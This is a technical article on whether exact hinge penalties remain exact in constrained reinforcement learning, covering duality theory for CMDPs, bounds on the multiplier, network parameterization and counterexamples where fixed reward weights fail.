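# Do exact penalty results hold for policies trained by noisy gradients on expected costs?

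## Exact penalties and constrained policy learning: the background

Constrained optimization seeks the best value of one quantity while keeping other quantities within limits. A penalty method turns such a problem into an unconstrained one by dropping the limits and subtracting from the objective a weighted penalty for breaking them. With many penalties, the new problem only approximates the original, and the approximation improves as the weight grows. With an exact penalty, the best point of the penalized problem is also the best point of the constrained one at some finite weight.

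The theory of exact penalties dates from the 1960s and mostly concerns functions that a computer can evaluate precisely. The problem is harder in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to earn reward. A neural network chooses the actions, and its average cost must stay under a limit, but the training algorithm can only estimate that cost from samples. Whether the classical guarantee holds in this setting depends on the theorem's assumptions.

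### The classical theorem

Let f(x) be the objective to maximize and g(x) ≤ b the constraint. The hinge penalty replaces this problem with

maximize f(x) − κ · max(0, g(x) − b),

where κ is the penalty weight. The term max(0, g(x) − b) is zero while the constraint holds and rises in proportion to the violation once it fails, so its graph has a kink at the limit. A well-behaved problem also has a Lagrange multiplier λ*, the rate at which the best attainable objective would rise if the limit were loosened a little. The theorem is that if κ exceeds λ*, the penalized problem and the constrained problem have exactly the same solutions. With several constraints and a penalty that adds up their violations, κ has to exceed the largest multiplier. This value is the exactness threshold.

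*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training policies under cost limits, contains a version of the exact penalty result with the usual conditions. The objective f is concave, so it has no separate peaks of different heights. The constraint function g is convex, so the permitted region has no dents or holes. Finally, some point satisfies the constraint with some margin, which is called the Slater condition.

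The proof uses the Lagrangian f(x) − λ*(g(x) − b), which the constrained solution x* also maximizes. The Lagrangian subtracts λ* for each unit above the limit and adds λ* for each unit below it. For any point that breaks the limit, the hinge subtracts κ per unit of excess, which is more than λ*, so the point's penalized value is below its Lagrangian value, which is at most f(x*). Points that respect the limit have no penalty, and x* is the best of them.

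The argument uses concavity and convexity only to guarantee that suitable multipliers exist. A proposition in *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), a paper on supervised fine-tuning, shows that the proof needs only finite multipliers at which no point, feasible or not, has a better Lagrangian value than the constrained solution. The result therefore also holds for nonconvex problems that meet this condition. The weight κ must be strictly above the threshold. For convex problems, Mangasarian's *Sufficiency of Exact Penalty Minimization* (1983) shows that x* is still an optimum when κ equals the largest multiplier, but only a larger weight guarantees that every optimum of the penalized problem respects the limit.

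Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, traces the idea to papers by Eremin in 1966 and Zangwill in 1967. Zangwill showed in *Non-Linear Programming Via Penalty Functions* that in the concave case a single unconstrained maximization, or at most a finite sequence of them, solves the constrained problem. Zangwill's threshold for the penalty weight does not require knowing the multipliers. It uses a point that satisfies the constraints with slack, and equals the gap between the optimal objective value and the value at that point, plus one, divided by the slack.

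Han and Mangasarian later published *Exact Penalty Functions in Nonlinear Programming* (1979), which Burke describes as perhaps the most widely referenced paper on the subject. They covered a family of kinked penalties and expressed the threshold in terms of the size of the multipliers. They also proved local versions for nonconvex problems, and the difference between global and local exactness matters for neural networks. Global exactness means that the two problems have the same best points, while local exactness means only that a constrained optimum is also the best point of the penalized problem within some neighborhood. Outside that neighborhood, a point that breaks the limit may score better.

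Some problems have no finite threshold. The perturbation function gives the best attainable objective for each amount of loosening or tightening of the limit, and its slope at zero is λ*. If that slope is infinite, no finite penalty weight can prevent small violations. Burke shows that a sufficient finite weight exists locally if and only if the problem is "calm", meaning that a small loosening improves the objective by at most an amount proportional to the loosening.

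An example from Han and Mangasarian fails the test. The problem is to minimize x₁ subject to x₁² ≤ x₂ and x₁² ≤ −x₂, and only the origin satisfies both constraints. Moving to x₁ = −1/(4κ) with x₂ = 0 lowers the objective by 1/(4κ) but adds a hinge penalty of only 1/(8κ). So at every penalty weight κ, a small violation lowers the penalized objective. The Slater condition excludes such cases because it requires a point that satisfies the constraints strictly, and no such point exists here.

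### Why the penalty needs a kink

Gradient methods work best on smooth functions, so a natural alternative is the quadratic penalty, a weight β times the square of max(0, g(x) − b). This penalty is smooth at the limit, but it is not exact because its slope there is zero. A small violation therefore adds almost nothing to the penalty, while the objective still improves at the rate λ* per unit of violation. If the constraint binds with λ* above zero, the optimum of the penalized problem always violates the constraint slightly.

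Nocedal and Wright's textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* extends the argument to any smooth penalty of this type for an equality constraint. Such a penalty has zero gradient at the boundary, but the objective generally does not, so the boundary point cannot be an optimum of their sum. With the quadratic penalty, the remaining violation is roughly proportional to λ* divided by the weight, so it vanishes only as the weight goes to infinity. As the weight grows, the problem becomes badly conditioned, with extreme curvature across the constraint boundary and ordinary curvature along it.

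Because of the kink, the penalized function has no gradient at the constraint limit, which is usually where the solution lies. Burke considers this the root of a long controversy over using exact penalties in algorithms. The weight κ is also hard to choose. If it is too small, the method converges to the wrong point, and if it is very large, the penalized function is hard to optimize. According to *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, this difficulty drove kinked penalties out of favor in the 1990s, until better rules for updating the weight revived interest in them.

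### Policies, costs and gradients

A Markov decision process is a model of step-by-step decision making. At each step an agent observes a state, picks an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. A policy π is the agent's rule for picking, and it gives each action a probability in each state. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) attaches one or more costs to each step as well. With a single cost, the formulation that Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, use for safe reinforcement learning comes to this:

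J_R(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ],  J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ]

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, the discount factor γ makes later steps count for less, and E is the average over the episodes that the policy produces. J_C is the expected cumulative cost and d is the cost limit. The limit applies only to the average, so a single episode's cost may be far above d if other episodes have lower costs.

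The hinge penalty is now J_R − κ · max(0, J_C − d). The linear penalty, J_R − w(J_C − d), is the Lagrangian with a fixed multiplier w. Optimizing it is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward rₜ − w·cₜ at each step, so standard algorithms apply without change. The hinge penalty can't be written as a reward at each step in this way, because it takes the maximum after the costs have been averaged.

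The averages J_R and J_C are both linear in the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Up to a constant factor, J_R is the sum of occupancy times reward over all state-action pairs, and J_C is the same sum with costs in place of rewards. A CMDP over all stochastic policies is a linear problem in the occupancy measure, and under the Slater condition it has the zero duality gap on which the classical theorem relies.

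A neural network offers no direct control over the occupancy measure. It has parameters θ, which determine the action probabilities π_θ(a | s), and training changes θ in small steps along a gradient. The policy gradient theorem makes it possible to estimate that gradient from experience alone. In its simplest form, an estimator known as REINFORCE, it is

∇J_R(θ) = E[ Σ γᵗ Gₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ],

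where Gₜ is the discounted reward from step t onward. The algorithm runs the policy for a batch of episodes and shifts probability toward actions in proportion to the reward that followed them. The same formula with costs in place of rewards yields ∇J_C. For a hinge penalty the two combine through a switch: the update follows ∇J_R while J_C is below d, and ∇J_R − κ∇J_C while it is above.

### A safe action and a risky one

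The smallest useful CMDP has one state, one step and two actions. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, the risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, and the policy takes the risky action with probability p. Expected reward and expected cost both equal p. With a cost limit of 0.3, the best permitted policy is p = 0.3. Loosening the limit by a small amount raises the best reward by the same amount, so λ* = 1.

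| Penalty | Objective to maximize | Best p |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | p − κ · max(0, p − 0.3) | 0.3 if κ > 1; 1 if κ < 1; anything from 0.3 to 1 if κ = 1 |
| Quadratic | p − β · max(0, p − 0.3)² | 0.3 + 1/(2β), capped at 1 |
| Linear | p − w(p − 0.3) | 0 if w > 1; 1 if w < 1; anything from 0 to 1 if w = 1 |

With the hinge penalty, each extra unit of p above the limit adds 1 to the reward and κ to the penalty. Exceeding the limit therefore lowers the objective for any weight κ above 1, and 1.1 works as well as 100. If κ is below 1, the objective keeps rising with p, so the optimum jumps to p = 1 and the policy always takes the risky action.

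Under the quadratic penalty, p moves away from the limit more gradually as the weight falls, but it never reaches the limit. A weight of 1 gives p = 0.8, a weight of 5 gives 0.4, and getting within 0.01 of the limit requires a weight of 50.

The linear penalty fails in a different way. Its objective is linear in p, so the optimum is at an endpoint unless the slope is zero. At w = 1, the correct penalty weight, the slope is zero and every value of p is optimal, so policies that break the limit score as well as the constrained solution, p = 0.3.

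The example also shows how loose a threshold can be when it is computed from a strictly feasible point. The policy p = 0 gives up 0.3 of reward and satisfies the constraint with 0.3 of slack. Zangwill's formula adds 1 to the reward given up and divides by the slack, which gives 1.3/0.3, or about 4.3. Mangasarian proved that the ratio bounds the multiplier even without the added 1. Here that ratio is 0.3/0.3 = 1, the true threshold.

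### What changes when a policy is learned

The example optimizes over p directly. A network with a single parameter θ would instead set p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and the penalized objective is not concave in θ because it flattens out as p approaches 1, where the gradients of reward and cost both approach zero. Larger networks can have many local optima. Gradient training can then be expected to reach only a stationary point, where the gradient is zero or, at a kink where the gradient doesn't exist, one of the subgradients is zero.

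Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-loop Algorithms for Stochastic Non-Convex Optimization with Weakly-Convex Constraints*, therefore aim for points that nearly satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, rather than for the global optimum. They show that a constant hinge weight still suffices if the violation has a slope of at least some fixed δ > 0 at every point that breaks the limit. The weight must then exceed roughly the steepest slope of the objective divided by δ. Even the one-parameter network fails this condition, because the slope of its cost is p(1 − p), which shrinks to zero as p approaches 1. The hinge with κ > 1 still has its optimum at p = 0.3 for this network, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. However, training is not guaranteed to reach that optimum from a bad starting point.

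Another difficulty is that the threshold λ* is unknown before training. It depends on the scale of the rewards, the environment and the limit. If the risky action's reward were 3 instead of 1, λ* would be 3, and a hinge weight of 2, which was safe before, would produce p = 1. The multiplier can be estimated during training, but *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* warns that such estimates may be inaccurate and may not yield a good weight far from the solution. According to Belouadah and colleagues, poorly tuned penalty weights in safe reinforcement learning lead to overly cautious policies or persistent violations, while primal-dual methods, which update the policy and the multiplier together, tend to lag and oscillate.

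Costs are also known only from samples. The algorithm needs the value of J_C to decide whether the hinge is active, but the average over a batch of episodes will sometimes fall on the wrong side of d. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) attributes the general problem to estimating a constraint's value and its gradient separately, which biases the penalty's gradient. Earlier work has avoided this bias by assuming noiseless constraints, or reduced it with extra evaluations at each update or with momentum and variance tracking.

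Random sampling does not always cause this problem. In *Hinge-Proximal Stochastic Gradient Methods for Convex Optimization with Functional Constraints*, Rajoriya, Pradhan and Rajawat (2025) draw one constraint at random from many and evaluate it exactly. Their penalty is an average of separate hinges, so the hinge for a randomly drawn constraint is an unbiased estimate of it. This reasoning does not carry over to a CMDP, where the penalty is a hinge applied to an expected cost.

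The right order of the two operations also depends on what the designer wants. At p = 0.3 the policy meets its limit exactly, but three episodes in ten still incur the full cost. That is acceptable if the cost is wear on a machine or a share of an energy budget. If the cost stands for an injury or a harmful answer, a designer may prefer a per-violation penalty on each offending step or episode. The constrained optimum of the CMDP may then be the wrong target.

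## Duality theory: exactness over all stochastic policies

Suppose the designer wants to limit average cost and searches over every stochastic policy, not only those a particular network can represent. Then, by a theorem about Lagrange multipliers, the hinge penalty is globally exact at a finite weight, even though the problem is not convex in the policy.

For a price λ ≥ 0 on each unit of cost, the dual function is

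D(λ) = max over π of [ J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) ].

D(λ) is never below the best constrained reward, because the λ term cannot lower the score of a policy that respects the limit. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes D(λ), and the duality gap is the amount by which this minimum exceeds the best constrained reward. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and the Slater condition holds.

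### Why the gap is zero

Expected reward is not a concave function of the action probabilities. For example, if an agent moves from a first state to a second with probability p, and there collects a reward of 1 with probability q, its expected reward is pq. This is 0 at p = q = 0 and 1 at p = q = 1, but only 1/4 at the midpoint p = q = 1/2, where a concave function would be at least 1/2. The standard theorems of convex optimization therefore do not apply to the problem in this form.

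The proof begins by changing variables from policies to occupancy measures. Because rewards are bounded, the sum over time and the expectation can change places, and the expected reward becomes

J_R(π) = (1/(1−γ)) Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a),  where ρ(s, a) = (1−γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

J_R and J_C are thus both linear in ρ, and the remaining question is which ρ a policy can produce. With finitely many states, they are the nonnegative solutions of the flow equations

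Σₐ ρ(s, a) = (1−γ) μ(s) + γ Σ T(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′),

where μ is the distribution of the first state, T gives the transition probabilities, and the last sum runs over all s′ and a′. These equations are linear, so the average of two solutions is again a solution. Each solution also belongs to an actual policy, which *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* recovers by dividing ρ(s, a) by the total occupancy of state s. For continuous states and actions, Paternain and colleagues rely on a 1988 theorem by Borkar that the set of occupancy measures is convex and compact.

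In the two-state example, averaging the occupancy measures of the two extreme policies gives p = 1/2 and q = 1. The agent reaches the second state half the time and always collects the reward there, so it earns 1/2, the average of the 0 and 1 that the extreme policies earn.

The next step concerns the perturbation function,

P(v) = max { J_R(π) : J_C(π) ≤ d + v },

where v is the change in the limit. Let π₁ be the best policy for the change v₁ and π₂ the best for v₂. Mixing their occupancy measures in proportions α and 1 − α produces a policy whose reward and cost are both the corresponding weighted averages. Its cost respects the limit d + αv₁ + (1−α)v₂, so the best reward under that limit is at least αP(v₁) + (1−α)P(v₂). Hence P is concave.

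A concave function lies on or below some straight line through each point inside its domain. The Slater condition places v = 0 inside the domain, since some policy can meet a slightly tighter limit. There is therefore a finite λ* with

P(v) ≤ P(0) + λ*v for every v,

and λ* is not negative, because loosening the limit never lowers the best reward. A policy with cost d + v earns at most P(v), so after paying the price λ* on v it has at most P(0). The best priced score is then no higher than the constrained optimum, and the gap is zero.

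The Slater condition matters less in a finite CMDP than this argument suggests. In that setting P is piecewise linear with finitely many pieces, so its slope just to the right of zero is finite even when no policy can meet a tighter limit. In the running example with d = 0, no policy has slack, but any hinge weight above 1 still gives the correct answer, p = 0.

The theorem does assume fixed transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that a gap can open when a policy must work across a range of possible models. The theorem does not depend on discounting. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses a strong duality theorem by Yu and colleagues for infinite-horizon problems that count the average reward per step. That theorem requires a "weakly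 communicating" process, roughly one in which the agent can always return to any state that matters in the long run. The paper also derives a counterpart of the inequality above for a learning run of T steps. With high probability, the learner's total reward exceeds the constrained optimum by at most λ* times its total violation, plus a noise term that grows like √T.

### From the price to the penalty

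The inequality P(v) ≤ P(0) + λ*v contains everything the hinge penalty needs. A policy that exceeds the limit by v > 0 earns at most P(0) + λ*v, and the hinge then subtracts κv. Its penalized score satisfies

J_R(π) − κv ≤ P(0) − (κ − λ*)v.

If κ > λ*, the right-hand side is below P(0) for every violation. The penalty is zero for policies within the limit, and the best of them score P(0). The penalized and constrained problems therefore have the same best policies, so exactness is global.

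This argument is shorter than the classical one because it compares only rewards and costs, not policies. It also gives the threshold when P is not concave. The hinge is exact if κ exceeds the largest value of (P(v) − P(0))/v over v > 0, which is the largest average gain per unit of violation. If P is concave, this ratio is largest for the smallest violations, where it approaches the slope of P at zero.

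As in the classical theorem, the weight κ must be strictly greater than λ*. At κ = λ*, a policy that exceeds the limit by v ties with the constrained optimum whenever P(v) = P(0) + λ*v. Such ties are normal in a finite CMDP because P is linear just to the right of zero. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* states its main exactness theorem for weights at or above the multiplier, but the proof in its appendix covers only weights strictly above it.

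A weight barely above λ* has a further drawback when training stops short of the optimum. If a policy's penalized score is within ε of the best, the last inequality gives

v ≤ ε/(κ − λ*).

*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* contains this bound, and *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) adapts a similar one from convex optimization to CMDPs. All weights above the threshold give the same optimum, but with a larger weight, a policy close to the best score can exceed the limit by less. In the running example with κ = 1.1, the policy p = 0.4 exceeds the limit by 0.1 but scores 0.4 − 0.11 = 0.29, only 0.01 below the best score of 0.3. With κ = 2, a policy within 0.01 of the best score can exceed the limit by at most 0.01.

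With several costs, P depends on a separate change vᵢ for each limit, and each limit has its own multiplier λᵢ*. If a policy exceeds some limits by amounts vᵢ, its reward is at most P(0) + Σ λᵢ*vᵢ, where the sum covers only those limits. A penalty that adds up the violations subtracts κ Σ vᵢ, so the threshold for κ is again the classical one, the largest multiplier. Separate weights also work if each exceeds its limit's multiplier. If the penalty counts only the largest violation, however, a policy can break several limits and be penalized for only one, so a guarantee needs a weight above the sum of the multipliers. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) uses a weight of at least twice that sum. Then κ − Σ λᵢ* is at least κ/2, so a policy within ε of the best penalized score can exceed any limit by at most 2ε/κ.

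The zero duality gap by itself shows only that the two problems have the same best value. Some policies that maximize the linearly penalized objective, reward minus λ* times cost, may still break the limit, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out.

### Bounding the unknown threshold

Mangasarian's bound on the unknown multiplier, which needs only one strictly safe policy, carries over to CMDPs. Let π̄ be a policy whose cost is at most d − m, so that it has a margin m > 0. Setting v = −m in the line above P gives J_R(π̄) ≤ P(−m) ≤ P(0) − λ*m, and therefore

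λ* ≤ (P(0) − J_R(π̄)) / m.

The right-hand side is at least the slope of the line between the points at −m and 0 on the graph of P. Because P is concave, it is no steeper at 0 than this line. Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024) derive the same bound from the dual function in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*.

In the running example, the safe action again gives the true threshold of 1, as does any other policy with p below 0.3, because P is a straight line there.

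The bound can be loose when the slope of P changes. If we add a third action to the example, with reward 0.8 and cost 0.2, the best policy under the limit of 0.3 mixes this action with the risky one and earns 0.825. Loosening the limit then raises the reward at a rate of only 0.25. The safe action gives a bound of 0.825/0.3 = 2.75, eleven times the true threshold. Always taking the new action leaves a margin of 0.1 and gives a bound of (0.825 − 0.8)/0.1 = 0.25, which is exact. A safe policy that earns a good reward can give a much better bound than one that earns no reward, even if its margin is smaller.

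The numerator contains P(0), the unknown optimum, so in practice an upper bound has to replace it. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no policy earns more than 1/(1−γ), so λ* ≤ 1/((1−γ)m). *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) caps the multiplier at this value during training. With γ = 0.99 and a margin of 5 units of cumulative cost, the cap is 100/5 = 20. If the designer knows that the safe policy earns at least 80, the cap falls to (100 − 80)/5 = 4.

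With several constraints, the safe policy must satisfy all of them with margin m, and the ratio then bounds the sum of the multipliers. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) gives this bound as 1/m, which is the ratio when total reward lies between 0 and 1. A weight above the bound is large enough whether the penalty is on the sum of the violations or on the worst violation.

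These bounds require a policy π̄ that is known to be safe and a reasonable estimate of its margin. The margin is easier to estimate than the cost of a policy in training, because π̄ stays fixed and the designer can run it as many times as necessary. But if the true margin is half the estimate, the true bound is twice the calculated one, and a weight chosen from the estimate may fall below the threshold.

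### What survives when a network represents the policy

The results so far cover all stochastic policies. A network with parameters θ represents only some of them, and the average of two occupancy measures that it can produce may not be one that it can produce. *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* notes that strong duality in general fails for the parameterized problem. Paternain and colleagues show that the loss is small if the network is flexible enough. They call a parameterization ε-universal if, for every policy π, some θ satisfies

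Σₐ | π(a | s) − π_θ(a | s) | ≤ ε in every state s,

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous actions.

Small errors in the action probabilities could add up over an infinite run, so the proof first bounds their total effect. Let x be the total absolute difference between the two occupancy measures. At each step, the difference in action probabilities contributes at most ε, and any difference in the agent's state distribution carries over to the next step, discounted by γ. Therefore x ≤ ε + γx, which gives x ≤ ε/(1−γ).

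If the reward per step is at most B_R in absolute value and the cost at most B_C, the theorem for one constraint is

P(0) ≥ D_θ* ≥ P(0) − (B_R + λ_ε B_C) · ε/(1−γ),

where D_θ* is the smallest value of the dual function over the parameterized policies, and λ_ε is the multiplier of a problem whose limit is tighter by B_C ε/(1−γ). The tighter limit compensates for the approximation error. A network that imitates the true optimum may slightly exceed the limit, so it has to imitate a policy with some slack instead, and λ_ε is the price of that slack. If the limit is already close to the lowest attainable cost, λ_ε can be very large and the bound says little.

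The factor ε/(1−γ) is correct only for values multiplied by 1−γ, which are per-step averages. The proof leaves out the 1−γ when it converts occupancy differences into differences of discounted sums, and with J_R and J_C as defined here, the error is of order ε/(1−γ)². For example, suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it slips into a state where it earns nothing forever, and every policy in the network's class slips with probability at least 0.001 per step. Then ε = 0.002, because the probability missing from one action is added to another. With γ = 0.99, the best possible value is 100 and the best value in the class is about 91, a loss of about 9. The published formula allows a loss of only 0.2, while the version with (1−γ)² allows 20.

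The hinge penalty has a similar approximate guarantee. Let η be the most that the approximation can change either the expected reward or the expected cost, and let λ_η be the multiplier when the limit is tightened by η. The class contains a policy that satisfies the limit and has an expected reward of at least P(0) − (1 + λ_η)η. Any policy in the class that exceeds the limit by v has a penalized objective of at most P(0) − (κ − λ*)v, so the best penalized policy in the class violates the limit by at most (1 + λ_η)η/(κ − λ*). The hinge penalty is therefore nearly exact at its global optimum for a flexible network, with a weight that does not depend on the network.

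Universality is easy to obtain for small problems. According to *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, a softmax table comes within ε of any stationary policy with parameters no larger than order log(|A|/ε), where |A| is the number of actions. The table has one parameter for each state and action, except for one reference action per state. Networks for continuous control are usually not universal. They typically output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, as Paternain and colleagues acknowledge. If the optimal constrained policy takes a fast route 30 percent of the time and a slow one otherwise, a single bell curve over steering angles cannot reproduce it, however large the network is.

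Even true universality guarantees only that a good θ exists, not that training will find it, and D_θ* is a global maximum over θ for each multiplier. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) concede in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* that gradient-based algorithms need not reach a global maximum. Both papers assume that the algorithm always ends within a fixed distance of the maximum value, and they justify this by the good performance of such algorithms in practice. That distance remains as an error in their convergence results, and neither a larger network nor a better choice of multiplier can remove it.

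A small experiment in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* separates the two kinds of error. An agent on a grid must cross one of two bridges to reach a goal, and it must avoid the bridge on the shorter route with 99 percent probability. When a shortest-path algorithm solved the Lagrangian problem exactly at each multiplier, the duality gap effectively vanished. When a single policy gradient step replaced the exact solution, the gap shrank more slowly, and the theory predicts only that it ends near zero. The experiment also merged neighboring grid cells so that the policy had to treat them alike. The gap grew as the cells became coarser, and at the coarsest setting the agent learned no successful policy. These results support the theorem's account of representation error, but the problem was small enough to solve exactly, and the experiment used adjustable multipliers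 rather than a fixed hinge penalty.

### Deterministic policies in continuous spaces

Many control systems use deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. In the running example, this restriction leaves only p = 0 and p = 1. The best permitted reward drops from 0.3 to 0 while the dual value stays at 0.3, so the duality gap is 0.3. The hinge penalty is still exact over these two policies, but the risky action has a penalized reward of 1 − 0.7κ, so the weight κ must exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43, instead of 1. A duality gap can therefore raise the threshold while leaving it finite.

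Rozada and colleagues prove that the duality gap closes again in continuous state and action spaces under two conditions. Some deterministic policy must satisfy the constraint with a margin, and the process must be non-atomic, meaning that the first state and every later state have zero probability of being any single point.

Non-atomicity works because randomness in the state can replace randomness in the policy. Suppose the agent in the running example sees a random number between 0 and 1 before it acts. The rule "take the risky action if the number is below 0.3" is deterministic, and its expected cost is exactly 0.3.

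The occupancy measures of deterministic policies do not form a convex set, so the original proof does not apply to them. Rozada and colleagues instead use the set of attainable pairs of expected reward and expected cost. A theorem by Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2019) implies that, in a non-atomic problem, this set is convex and deterministic policies attain every pair that stochastic policies attain. The perturbation function is therefore the same concave function as before, and the threshold λ* for the hinge penalty is also the same.

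The authors consider non-atomicity a mild condition because physical systems usually contain continuous noise. But a simulator with deterministic dynamics violates it, since each state and action lead to a single next state. The theorem also allows any rule from states to actions, including rules that switch back and forth between actions over very small regions, which a smooth network may approximate poorly. The authors' training algorithm needs further assumptions, including that the regularized long-run value of an action is concave in the action.

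## Counterexamples: optimal policies that no fixed reward weight produces

A designer who subtracts λ* times the cost from the reward at every step and runs a standard algorithm on the result may not solve the constrained problem. The zero duality gap means only that the best linearly penalized score at the weight λ* equals the best constrained reward. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls relying on the penalized reward the scalarization fallacy, because a policy with the best penalized score may still break the cost limit, or may leave part of it unused and earn less reward.

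The linear penalty turns a finite CMDP into an ordinary decision process, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. The constrained problem may have only stochastic optimal policies. These also maximize the penalized reward at λ*, so in that case a deterministic policy that does not solve the constrained problem achieves the same penalized reward, as do mixtures of the two.

In the running example, the limit d affects the linear penalty only through the constant wd. So with w = 1, limits of 0.3 and 0.7 produce the same training problem, although the correct policies are p = 0.3 and p = 0.7 respectively.

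The starting distribution can matter in the same way. Szepesvári describes a process with a left and a right state in which only the first step counts. The agent starts on the left with probability b. There it can stay, for no reward and no cost, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. If it starts on the right, it gets a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. The expected cost must not exceed zero, so an agent that starts on the left may move right with probability at most (1 − b)/b. This limit is 2/3 for b = 0.6 and 1/4 for b = 0.8, but the correct weight is 1 in both cases. An unconstrained decision process has a policy that is optimal for every starting distribution.

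### How much randomness a cost limit requires

An optimal policy needs little randomness. Its occupancy measure solves a linear program with one flow equation for each state and one inequality for each limit. With |S| states and n limits, this program has an optimum at a corner of the feasible region where at most |S| + n variables are nonzero, so some optimal policy uses at most |S| + n state-action pairs. Szepesvári credits this result to Altman's book on CMDPs and concludes that the policy needs to randomize in at most n states. With a single limit, randomizing between two actions in one state is enough, however large the problem is.

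A stationary policy that randomizes in one state does so at every visit. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that this repeated randomization is unnecessary with discounted costs. Some optimal policy stops randomizing after a certain step, and until then randomization adds at most n actions in total.

*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves the bound of n randomizing states for long-run average costs, under the further condition that every deterministic policy leads to a single set of states that the process keeps revisiting, whatever the starting state.

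### The monitoring problem

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* contains an example in which the correct weights provide no information about the policy. An agent moves among three states, R₀, R₁ and R₂, and its action determines the next state. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂. From R₁ or R₂ it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in R₁ and at least a third in R₂, and it should spend as much of the rest as possible in R₀. (A cost of −1 for each step in a region, with a limit of −1/3, puts each requirement in the usual form.)

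Meeting the two requirements takes two thirds of the time, so no policy can spend more than a third in R₀. Choosing each allowed action with probability 1/2 reaches that limit. Each state is then entered from two states that each move to it with probability 1/2, so the long-run shares are equal.

Other random policies work too. If the agent goes from R₀ to R₁ with probability q, it can leave R₁ with probability q and leave R₂ with probability 1 − q. But from a fixed starting state, every optimal stationary policy randomizes in all three states, although there are only two limits. The bound of n randomizing states does not apply, because an agent that stays whenever it can will remain in R₁ or R₂ forever, depending on where it started.

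Now suppose the designer drops the requirements and pays 1 for each step in R₀, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂. Subtracting the constant (λ₁ + λ₂)/3 gives the Lagrangian. Up to swapping R₁ and R₂, these are all the cases:

| Weights | Best behavior | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| λ₂ < λ₁ < 1 | Alternate between R₀ and R₁ | No time in R₂ |
| λ₁ = λ₂ < 1 | Return to R₀ after every step elsewhere | Half the time in R₀, too little in R₁ and R₂ together |
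| λ₂ < λ₁ = 1 | Any mix of R₀ and R₁ | No time in R₂ |
| λ₁ > 1 and λ₁ > λ₂ | Stay in R₁ | No time in R₀ or R₂ |
| λ₁ = λ₂ > 1 | Stay in R₁ or R₂ | No time in R₀ |
| λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 | Anything | Anything |

Only the last pair of weights makes the constrained optimum a best policy. Every step then has the same value, 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, so every policy scores 1/3. This is also the best constrained reward, as the zero duality gap requires. However, the gradient of the objective is zero everywhere, so it does not steer a training algorithm toward the correct policy.

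### Making the multiplier part of the state

An agent with memory can solve the monitoring problem without randomness by repeating the cycle R₀, R₁, R₁, R₀, R₂, R₂, which spends a third of the time in each state. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* likewise proves that a deterministic round-robin policy is optimal when there is one limit on average cost.

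*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* uses the multipliers as this memory. The policy takes both the state and the current multipliers as input. During training, the algorithm samples states and multipliers together and maximizes the weighted reward for each sample, which any reinforcement learning method can do. During execution, the agent runs the trained policy for T₀ steps at a time and then updates each multiplier:

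λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ − (η/T₀) Σ (rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) − cᵢ)).

Here η is a step size, cᵢ is the required share of time in region i, and rᵢ is 1 for each step the agent spends there and 0 otherwise. The multiplier for a region rises while the agent spends less than the required share of its time there and falls while it spends more.

With η = 0.5 and T₀ = 10, the agent in the monitoring problem left R₁ at every opportunity while λ₁ was below 1 and began to stay once λ₁ passed 1. Neither behavior solves the problem, and no block of ten steps had the right proportions, but on average the agent spent one third of its time in R₁.

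If some policy meets every requirement by a positive margin, the rewards are bounded, and each block gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run averages, then an agent using this method meets the requirements in the long run with probability one. Its expected average reward is also within ηB²/2 of the constrained optimum, where B bounds the differences rᵢ − cᵢ.

The reward bound follows from squaring the update. Let gₖ be the vector of average differences in block k. Then

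|λₖ₊₁|² ≤ |λₖ|² − 2η λₖ·gₖ + η²|gₖ|².

Summing this over many blocks, starting from λ₀ = 0, shows that the average of λₖ·gₖ is at most η/2 times the average of |gₖ|². The policy for λₖ maximizes the weighted score, so its expected reward is at least the constrained optimum minus the expected value of λₖ·gₖ. Averaging that inequality over the blocks gives the bound.

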